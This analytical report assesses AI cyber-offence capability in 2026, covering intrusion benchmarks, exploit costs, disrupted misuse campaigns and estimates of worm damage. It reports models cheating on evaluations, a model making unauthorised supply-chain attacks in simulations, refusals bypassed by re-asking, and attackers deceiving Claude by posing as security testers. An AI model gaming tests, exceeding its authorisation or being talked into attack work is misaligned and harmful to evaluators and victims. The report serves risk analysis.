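| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Closed | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 0 of 10 | 11 |
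| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Small errors compound over a 32-step intrusion, so a fairly small gain in reliability per step can take a model from failing most attempts to completing most of them. This helps explain the speed of the change. If a model had the same independent chance of passing each step and could not retry, it would complete about 27% of its runs with a 96% chance per step (0.96³²) and about 72% with a 99% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because models can retry in practice.

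AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. AISI doesn't know whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

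The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model an average success rate of 59%, against 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI lists scores on the same scenarios for several earlier models, including 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Irregular also gave Astra 226 tasks on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for its predecessor. It also discovered several zero-days. One of them, in a widely used database system, lets anyone who can reach the server run commands on it. Neither model solved any of the hardest tasks.

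Astra improved on its predecessor in almost every area except evading detection, where it scored 52% on short tasks and its predecessor scored 51%. Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems slightly at odds with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives Astra the company's top cyber rating, "Critical", for its ability to attack many well-protected systems. Both statements can be true if "well-protected" and "fully hardened" mean different things, though many hospitals and water utilities fit neither description.

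### What an exploit costs in human labour

The Windows test allows a rough price comparison between the model and a human expert. The eight full exploits cost $15,700. If that excludes the $2,200 spent on the crashes, the total was $17,900, or about $2,240 per exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview has written exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Those were different exploits, but if "weeks" means two 40-hour weeks, an expert would be cheaper only at a wage below $28 an hour. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the expert would cost $8,000 per exploit, between three and four times as much as the model.

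This saving is smaller than talk of a revolution suggests, though the comparison is imperfect. It understates the model's cost by leaving out the wages of the Anthropic staff who built the test. It also understates the human's cost, because it includes the cost of the model's failures but assumes that the human never spends two weeks on a flaw and gives up. The saving in time is much larger than the saving in money. An attacker can run twenty copies of a model at once and have the results the same day, whereas few criminal groups could find twenty people able to write a Windows kernel exploit at any wage.

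At these prices, an individual professional hacker (TA2 on the threat-actor scale), with up to $10,000, could buy four such exploits. A hobbyist (TA1), with $1,000, could not count on getting even one, although Mythos Preview wrote one exploit for an older Linux flaw for under $1,000. A search like the one on OpenBSD would exceed a TA2 actor's budget. Costs are falling, however. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than its predecessor's at the same price per token.

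Once inside a network, attackers need very little money for computing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese open-weight models. None of the three is known to have finished the attack, so these are prices for partial attacks. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours the attack takes. A model that finished three runs in ten would cost less per completed attack as long as each run cost less than $600.

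### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can cut off attackers who use an open-weight model, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare for a new capability as open models take to catch up with closed ones.

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the difference in age between an open model and the closed model it matches. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI made little special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated the lag.

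If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of equal skill would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI warns against that extrapolation because GLM-5.2 matched models from before the April jump. The next open model it tested, Kimi K3, which appeared in July, supports the warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US government's testing centre, reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten runs, three months after a closed model first did so. But it wrote no full exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models averaged 20.

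In mid-2026, open-weight models were slightly behind the leading models at moving through a weakly defended network and much further behind at writing exploits. Exploit writing is the skill that matters in Halstead and Righetti's worm scenario, so the larger lag is the relevant one.

Safeguards on the open models hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network.

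### What AI adds to a person's skill

In all these tests, a model worked by itself in a set-up that specialists had built, so the results don't measure uplift. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't, and none of the tests did this.

In Anthropic's reports, the most direct evidence about beginners is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues write that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious, remotely exploitable flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They don't say how many engineers tried or how many failed. The engineers were also professional programmers with an unrestricted model and security researchers as colleagues, advantages that a hobbyist lacks.

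Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their experiment did not test this, because Anthropic's specialists picked the flaws, set up the target machine, produced the reconstructed code in advance and wrote the tools for running and checking each attempt. Someone without expertise would have to do all of that first, perhaps with the model's help. But the set-up was deliberately simple, and once a skilled person has built and shared a similar one, unskilled attackers can use it too.

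There is better evidence that models now need less help from experts. An independent research company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, but Mythos Preview did it without any. If a model can do a whole job after one short request, the requester's skill matters less for that job, and novices should gain more from the help than professionals. Professionals may still gain more in total, because they know which flaws are worth exploiting and what to do after breaking into a system.

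### From the laboratory to a real network

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that success in laboratory tests carries over to real attacks. AISI's test networks have no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that the goal could be reached. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. AISI planned tests with active monitoring and real-time response, because tests on undefended networks will soon no longer show differences between the best models.

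The weakness most likely to limit AI-assisted attackers is detection, because a model that tries thousands of things quickly creates a lot of activity for defenders to notice. Astra's flat score on evasion suggests that getting better at writing exploits doesn't automatically make a model stealthier, although the test used short tasks rather than a long intrusion under observation. Stealth matters less for worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which did their damage openly within hours. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker also needs time and resources to choose targets, deliver the exploit and profit from the result.

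The tests can also overstate ability when models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts that a real target would not offer. Xiao and colleagues guarded against this by having a separate AI agent rerun each Windows exploit and check for cheating. Attackers would also have to keep the model on task, because extra attacks could draw attention to a theft meant to go unnoticed. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

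Other features of the tests make them understate the threat. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget, which a state could easily pay for. The researchers' rules also restricted the models, since attackers can combine AI with stolen passwords, bribed insiders and exploits they already have. Unlike testers, attackers can also pick the weakest of thousands of organisations.

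On balance, the results apply well to poorly defended organisations and to software that people are slow to patch. They are a weak guide to attacks on a large bank with a good security team. They also do not show whether a model can write an elite exploit for software as common as Windows or Linux, which matters most for the risk of a very large worm. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a model at the level of Mythos, released with open weights and no safeguards, would give many moderately skilled hackers the ability to write such exploits.

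### A study that could settle the question

Halstead and Righetti's survey defined its AI scenario, "Elite Exploit Uplift", by the result of a hypothetical study in which 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with AI for three months, develop an elite exploit. Researchers could run a version of this study. They would recruit hackers at about the TA2 level and randomly assign them to two groups, one with a frontier model whose safeguards are off and one with only ordinary tools. Both groups would get the same time, money and targets, and the targets would be current, fully patched versions of common software. Judges who did not know who had used AI would test the exploits on isolated machines. A second stage would put the same people on a copy of a company network with a working security team and record how far they got before the team noticed them.

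The study would not need to be very large. If 2% of hackers succeeded without AI and 25% succeeded with it, 40 people in each group would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding a third group, made up of novices using the model, would show whether it can substitute for skill or only helps people who already have some.

The difficulties are mostly practical. The study would need 80 skilled people for three months, or 20 years of expert labour. If it succeeded, it would produce several of the most dangerous exploits in existence, and the organisers would have to guard them until the makers had patched the flaws. The model under test would also probably be out of date before the judges had finished, because at AISI's February estimate, the length of task that models can handle grows by more than half in three months.

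## Whether attackers are using AI to do more harm

Criminals and government hackers use AI in real attacks, and in some cases AI has carried out most of the attack. It is much harder to show that using AI has led attackers to do more harm. AI companies know the most about individual attacks, because they can read what attackers typed into their models. Government agencies count incidents, but often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

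### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the attempts succeeded. The company believes it was the first documented cyberattack that ran at scale largely without human intervention.

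Human operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Copies of Claude then mapped the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve an exploit, authorise the use of stolen passwords and decide what to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

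Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. This figure measures AI's share of the labour, not how much harm it added. A state can hire more hackers instead, and Anthropic does not estimate how many of the 30 organisations the group would have attacked without Claude. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools. Claude also slowed its operators by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its claims.

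### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Most attackers use AI less ambitiously. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. Much of the activity was preparation, and about two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. 84% used it to help evade defences, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

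The researchers also scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how much the model could help with the request, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, attackers asked for less help with phishing and more help with tasks that suggest they were already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts.

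This is evidence that attackers are giving AI more dangerous work, but it does not show that damage rose by the same proportion, because the score counts potential harm as well as actual harm. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The Chinese espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

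### Faster and larger attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases, so they are weak evidence about the average attacker. Four of the cases show how the work was divided.

| Attackers | What AI did | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
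| Russian-speaking spies | Ran phishing, moved through networks, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Directed the intrusions and refined the automated workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records stolen from one government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it | Explored victims' systems, wrote and ran scripts, extracted data | Set general goals and extorted the victims | Data stolen from about 200 customers of one software provider |
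| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Searched security products and network equipment for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Built the system and took part in some intrusions | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month; about 50 organisations targeted |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) | Helped write a new exploit, studied targets and reviewed code | Chose political targets and directed the agents | About 140,000 records stolen, including people's political opinions |

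The ShinyHunters cases are the best evidence that AI changed the scale of an attack. After breaching the software provider, one affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Some of this reach came from the choice of victim, because breaching a software provider can also give attackers access to its customers. AI seems to have let the attackers work quickly in unfamiliar systems. Anthropic notes that the operators often did not understand the networks they were stealing from and left the details to the model.

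Attackers normally lose time rewriting their malware once a security company learns to recognise it. The Russian spies had AI agents that checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, altered it until it went undetected. Anthropic says that "at least in theory" a capable attacker can now change its tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, which have stricter safeguards. So the attackers carried out these operations with models that were much worse at writing exploits.

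The European Commission said that hackers used an AI tool in an attack on it in October 2026. This was the first time the EU had reported such an attack, according to AP's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's decision to take several services offline as a precaution. The Commission knew of no ransom demand.

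The Commission did not name the tool or explain what it did. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that an EU official told Politico the tool was ARTEX, a publicly available hacking program. The attackers' use of AI is therefore well established, but it is unclear whether they needed it to carry out the attack.

### The Binance theft

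The Binance theft cost far more than any of these attacks, and AI's part in it is much less clear. Hackers took $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. AP's *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026) describes the theft as a record. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, but North Korea denies any role.

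*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance found it and replaced the machine, but the hackers had already gathered information about the development team. In September, they approached a software engineer with a fake job offer, and during the second interview they had the engineer download a test assignment containing malware. In October, they spread from that engineer's machine to two others, and by October 29 they had reached the tools that control the company's cryptocurrency wallets.

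Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. Those tools helped the hackers reach the wallet engineers' machines, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The hackers therefore used AI first as bait and then to move through the company. Binance's list does not mention any AI system that the hackers ran themselves.

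Greig points out that the tactics resemble dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years, which suggests that the hackers could have managed most of the campaign without AI. The hijacked AI tool may have made the rest of the campaign possible, but in that case AI was a weakness in the victim's defences. The hackers could also have used AI to write malware or prepare the interviews without Binance being able to tell, though there is no public evidence that they did.

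The theft was more than six times the $1 billion threshold for a large-scale attack, but it is not a clear case of an AI-assisted one. A forecast of whether a large-scale AI-assisted attack would happen in 2026 could therefore be scored right or wrong depending on how the question was worded.

### Has exploitation risen?

Software makers are finding more flaws. The project that maintains the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in the autumn of 2026. But incident numbers had not climbed steeply by September, as they should have if attackers were exploiting flaws as fast as defenders were finding them (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review on November 3, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK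 faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency's head, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months.

In the year to the end of August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). Most successful attackers used known flaws, stolen passwords or deception. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, among them phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) counts state activity in early 2026. None of these totals separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

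Three weeks after the review, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using AI programs built for authorised security testing and running them on cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The programs work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little. But the NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and said a typical attacker could already get any capability the tools provided.

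Both statements can be true. If attackers use AI for break-ins they used to do by hand, AI-assisted attacks will rise while the total barely changes. The review year also ended just before the rise began. The NCSC says that these programs generate a lot of easily noticed activity on a network, so investigators probably catch a larger share of the attacks that use them than of stealthier ones.

Another, more worrying explanation for the missing surge is that attackers have been short of labour, which AI supplies. They already have more unpatched systems than they can exploit, so another thousand known flaws may not help them much until they have the labour to use them. The autumn figures fit an early stage of AI easing this shortage, but they fit a modest and lasting increase in petty attacks about as well. Incident counts for the first half of 2027, including the losses from each incident,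 would help to distinguish between the two.

### Who would release a worm

An attacker who could cause billions of dollars in damage may not want to. The history of worms shows how much attackers' goals differ.

Individuals released many worms between 1998 and 2005, often for petty reasons. Onel de Guzman, the student in Manila who wrote ILOVEYOU, later said he wanted to steal passwords so he could use the internet without paying. In 2004 a German teenager, Sven Jaschan, released Sasser, which spread between Windows machines without anyone opening a file. The major worms since then have come from states.

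Criminals have commercial reasons to avoid worms. A worm infects whoever it can reach, including many people who cannot pay, whereas an extortionist can pick a rich victim. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from a single intrusion. A worm that shuts hospitals in many countries also leads police in many countries to pursue its maker. And it uses up a valuable exploit, because software makers rush to fix the flaw once the worm starts spreading.

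States have the same reason to save their exploits. The NSA could use EternalBlue for years because the flaw it exploited stayed secret. A government that releases a worm also risks retaliation and damage at home, as when Russia's NotPetya hit Russian firms. North Korea and Russia still released worms in 2017, and the experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed disagreed widely about how willing states are to do it again.

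Restraint that works well in a small group can fail in a large one, so wider access to AI could be dangerous even if the typical hacker isn't reckless. As an invented example, suppose 30 actors can build a destructive worm and each has a 1% chance of releasing one in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one release that year is about 26%. If AI gives the same ability to 50,000 people, each with only a 0.01% chance of releasing a worm, the chance of at least one release rises above 99%. Halstead and Righetti conclude that many actors would probably use the ability if AI made it easy to get.

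The newcomers of 2026 offer mixed evidence. The French-speaking hacktivist stole data and planted hidden access but is not reported to have destroyed anything, and the ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money. This is mildly reassuring, but none of them is known to have had an elite exploit, so how they would use one is unknown. Fear of arrest does not seem to have made all of them careful. One affiliate left the address of an attack server exposed and sold stolen card details through a website whose name imitated the French national police.

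The aftermath of the EternalBlue leak suggests that a hobbyist would also need more than the exploit to carry out an attack. If AI could write only the exploit, the rest of the work would still deter many people. An agent that could carry out the whole attack from one request would remove that work too, and an angry person would no longer have weeks of effort during which they might change their mind.

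### Why AI's part is hard to prove

A company that has been hacked can examine its machines, but it can't see whether a person or an AI issued the commands. The Chinese group's agents used standard security tools that human hackers also use. Speed is a clue, since Claude sent several requests a second at its busiest, but ordinary scanning programs are fast too.

AI companies can see only the requests sent to their own models, a limit Anthropic acknowledges. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has a record. Stolen API keys (codes that let a program use a model and charge the owner) also make attackers' requests harder to identify. The hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on other people's keys, so its traffic was mixed with that of legitimate customers.

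Even complete records would not show what the attackers would have done without AI, which is the hardest question to answer. Anthropic tries to judge this from the speed, scale and depth of each operation, and concludes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators saw the evidence, so their opinion is informed, but they had no comparable group of attackers working without AI. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because publishing these reports supports the case for the kind of safeguards it builds but also means admitting that criminals found its product useful.

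Better reporting would help with some of this. Guru and colleagues point out that the ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for an AI system that runs a whole attack or decides by itself where to go next, so investigators have no common way to record such behaviour. With those entries, investigators could report which stages AI carried out and whether the evidence came from recovered instructions, a provider's logs or a guess based on the speed of the attack. They could also report the time between the break-in and the theft. Victims may not want to publish these details, but they could give them to a national agency in confidence.

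Agencies could publish separate counts of AI-assisted and other attacks, with the losses from each, which would show whether AI was adding attacks or replacing human work. AI companies could report how many accounts they examined and when they changed their detection methods. Anthropic could also run its current detectors over whatever records it still holds from early 2025. That would show how much of the rise from 33% to 56% came from changes in attackers' behavior rather than changes in detection.

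## How much damage one attack could do

NotPetya, the costlier of the two worms of 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. Estimates for a worse version range from tens of billions of dollars to trillions. Several of these estimates are extrapolated from the 2017 worms, so they can't be more reliable than the estimates of what those worms cost.

### Counting the losses

The direct victims of a cyberattack lose money mainly because they have to pay to clean or replace machines and they lose business while the machines are down. They may also face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Customers who can't get what they ordered and suppliers who stop receiving orders lose money too, even if the malicious software never reaches them.

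Estimates of the damage from the same attack could differ widely, even when made honestly. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) explain in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a report for the US Congress, that a company may recover its lost sales later or lose the customers for good. Idle staff receive the wages they would have received anyway, so the cost of their lost time is a matter of judgement. Many victims also don't disclose attacks because they fear lawsuits, a falling share price or further attacks. In a 2003 survey of 530 American organisations, 75% reported losses but only 47% could quantify them. The economy can also lose less than the victim does, for example when customers of a crippled shipping firm book with a rival.

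At least one careful study, *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), has estimated the losses from NotPetya. It identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the worm had hit directly. These companies reported losses of $1.8 billion in total, ranging from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck. The study then compared their customers with similar firms that did not buy from them, and conservatively estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The victims' own suppliers showed no significant losses.

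The total of $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars, could be too high or too low. Halstead and Righetti point out that it doesn't count competitors' gains and some of the lost sales were only delayed. But it leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where 75% of the infections occurred. Adding a rough allowance for the missing victims gives $17 billion. A cruder method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the study and settle on about $10 billion, or roughly $17,000 per infected machine.

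The estimate for WannaCry is weaker. WannaCry did less harm to each machine than NotPetya, so $17,000 for each of its 230,000 infections gives an upper limit of about $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti's best guess is $1 billion, which they scaled up from a study's estimate that the attack cost English hospitals £6 million. They have little confidence in this guess, with good reason, since the British government put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, about fifteen times the study's estimate.

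### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Luck and design limited the damage from both worms. Hutchins stopped WannaCry within hours, NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, and a patch was available before either worm appeared. Halstead and Righetti estimate what the worms would have cost in 2017 without those limits.

One method estimates the damage if WannaCry had kept spreading at its early rate, with infections doubling about every 1.2 hours. It assumes a cost of roughly $8,700 per machine, between the low and high estimates for WannaCry. At that cost, the 230,000 machines infected in the first seven hours represent $2 billion of damage. Two more hours of spread would bring the total to about 730,000 machines (230,000 × 2^(2/1.2)) and $6 billion. Thirteen hours after the seven-hour mark, the worm would have reached all 400 million or so vulnerable machines, if none had the patch, and the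 damage would be $3.9 trillion, nearly 5% of the world's annual output.

Two other methods apply Ukraine's experience of NotPetya to the whole world.

| Worst case | Calculation | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry with no off switch | Infections double every 1.2 hours | $6 billion after 2 more hours, $210 billion after 8, $3.9 trillion after 13 |
| NotPetya worldwide, by output | 0.5% of world GDP | $408 billion |
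| NotPetya worldwide, by machines destroyed | 5% of 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $50 billion |

Halstead and Righetti report $25 billion for the last method, but their own inputs give $50 billion. The method counts only the price of new computers, so it underestimates the total damage.

They doubt totals above $200 billion because a worm cannot keep doubling its infections. It runs out of new machines to infect, and the slowdown gives defenders time to disconnect systems and install patches. Their "subjective guess" is that totals above $100 billion are also doubtful, because damage grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds much less damage.

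As a check, they use a scenario from the insurance industry. *Bashe attack* (2019), by CyRiM, a Singapore-based project backed by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and others, describes ransomware that arrives by email, encrypts a company's computers and forwards itself to everyone in the victims' address books. In the mildest version, it infects about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and costs $85 billion. Of this, $50 billion is lost output and spending, $8 billion is cleanup and $1 billion is ransoms. Companies that the malware never reached lose the other $26 billion. The two harsher versions cost $159 billion and $193 billion.

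The mildest version most closely resembles an unchecked WannaCry, so Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst case in 2017 was around $100 billion. It works out at about $2,800 per infected machine, a sixth of their figure for NotPetya. At that rate, WannaCry would have cost $67 billion instead of $210 billion if it had spread for eight more hours.

Security has improved since 2017. Microsoft said that WannaCry infected no known users of Windows 10, then its newest operating system. Halstead and Righetti therefore think the worst cases of 2017 are near the top of what a worm could do now, and they use about $150 billion, from the Bashe scenarios, as a rough upper bound for their risk model.

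This limit is less firm than it sounds. The harshest Bashe scenario exceeds it, and CyRiM describes the scenarios as a stress test, not a prediction. The imagined malware also relies on someone opening an email, so a worm with an elite exploit might spread further. CyRiM assumes the typical affected company loses about 15% of its computers, but NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank.

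The bound also applies only to worms that damage data. For an attack on cloud services, Fortune (2017) reports a Lloyd's estimate of $53 billion on average and up to $121.4 billion. Lloyd's has also published scenarios of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion for a blackout in the north-eastern United States, and $3.5 trillion over five years for an attack on the financial system. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, gives such figures little credence because they extrapolate so far from so little data. Amodei's "hundreds of billions" for a swarm of AI agents is above the bound for worms, so damage on that scale would require either a faster worm than Bashe or a different kind of harm.

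### The dispute over the early email worms

On many popular lists, the costliest cyberattacks are email worms from the early 2000s, ahead of the attacks of 2017. Johansmeyer's dataset of 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998 puts Sobig (2003) and Mydoom (2004) at about $73 billion each in 2025 dollars, Klez at nearly $40 billion, and NotPetya (2017) at $13 billion.

Many of the largest totals come from mi2g, a London firm that sold security services. *Virus Damage Worst on Record for August* (Gaudin, 2003) reported mi2g's figure of $29.7 billion for Sobig only weeks after the outbreak. The firm kept its model secret, and its totals included damage to reputations and falls in share prices. Cashell and colleagues compared mi2g's estimates with those of another consultancy, Computer Economics. The last column shows the figures Johansmeyer chose, before adjusting for inflation.

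| Worm | mi2g | Computer Economics | Johansmeyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobig | $30.91 billion | $1.10 billion | $37 billion |
| Klez | $14.89 billion | $0.75 billion | $18.9 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion | $15 billion |
| Code Red | $2.62 billion | $2.75 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Slammer | $1.05 billion | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |

The consultancies' damage estimates roughly agree for the smaller worms but differ by a factor of 28 for Sobig. Their estimates for ILOVEYOU are identical, but Johansmeyer chose a figure almost twice as high because several popular articles repeat it.

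Halstead and Righetti suspect that the early totals are too high by a factor of ten or more. Nobody has published the calculations behind them, and mi2g had a commercial reason to attract attention with large numbers. The annual cost of major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003 in mi2g's data, while losses in the survey of American organisations rose 1.6-fold. If the survey's trend is right, the cost in 2003 was about $4 billion, not $120 billion. But the survey is unreliable because its respondents were not a random sample and a few large losses could change the total.

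Johansmeyer considers mi2g credible and thinks perhaps the best sign of this is that other experts criticized it. That is an odd argument, since unreliable firms attract criticism too. He admits the data are weak, and wrote in The Loop that many estimates gain "at least a veneer of respectability" from being republished repeatedly.

His choices make more sense given his main claim that cyber catastrophes cost far less than natural disasters. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) estimates that all cyber catastrophes since 1998 have cost about $350 billion, compared with $635.8 billion for natural disasters in 2024 alone. High estimates of cyber losses are cautious for that argument, because the conclusion holds even if they are exaggerated, but they could lead a forecaster to overestimate how often enormous attacks happen.

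In Johansmeyer's figures, ten events between 1998 and 2025, all of them worms, caused at least $10 billion in damage. That is about one every three years, or roughly a 30% chance of at least one in any given year. If the totals for the nine worms before 2009 are ten times too high, only NotPetya still reaches $10 billion, and the annual chance falls to about 4%. Sentinel uses a threshold of $15 billion and counts the early worms among its precedents. Nine events reach that threshold in Johansmeyer's figures, but none do if the early totals are ten times too high.

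Halstead and Righetti make the stronger argument, but they show only that the high totals are unreliable, not that the low ones are right. A forecaster who gave Johansmeyer's totals a one-in-four chance of being correct would start from a base rate of about 10% a year at the $10 billion threshold, before adjusting for improvements in security since 2008.

### Why the rarest attacks matter most

A worm that spreads for a few more hours can do ten times the damage, so losses differ by large multiples. Such losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare, extreme cases make up most of the total. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya together cost $11 billion, which averages about $650 million a year from 2009 to 2025, and that NotPetya accounts for 91% of the total. In Johansmeyer's list, four of the 24 events account for about 60% of the losses.

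The same pattern appears in forecasts. Halstead and Righetti asked experts to estimate the probability of different amounts of damage from computer worms in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI. The median estimate was 20% for damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and 0.095% for damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Damage in the second range is 10,000 times as large but was judged about 200 times less likely, so it contributes about 47 times as much to expected damage. If the median had been 0.01%, that contribution would be about nine-tenths smaller, and no historical record could show which estimate was better.

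Years without a very large attack are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. If a $150 billion attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, it adds $1.5 billion to expected annual damage, more than twice the annual average since 2009. Yet there is an 84% chance (0.99¹⁷) that no such attack would happen in seventeen years.

### Who would pay

Wealthy companies offer attackers the largest ransoms but can also afford the best protection. In *Who Pays*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, Surnow argues that the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks may therefore fall on small firms and on firms outside the United States. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to about 50 organisations that run critical infrastructure and later to about 200, most of them multinationals. Smaller firms may lack both access to such models and the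 staff to use them. An attack that costs a large company millions could bankrupt a small one, leaving the market to fewer and larger companies. Surnow expects firms with early access to the best models to suffer less, as will less digital industries such as farming and mining, and expects security vendors to gain business.

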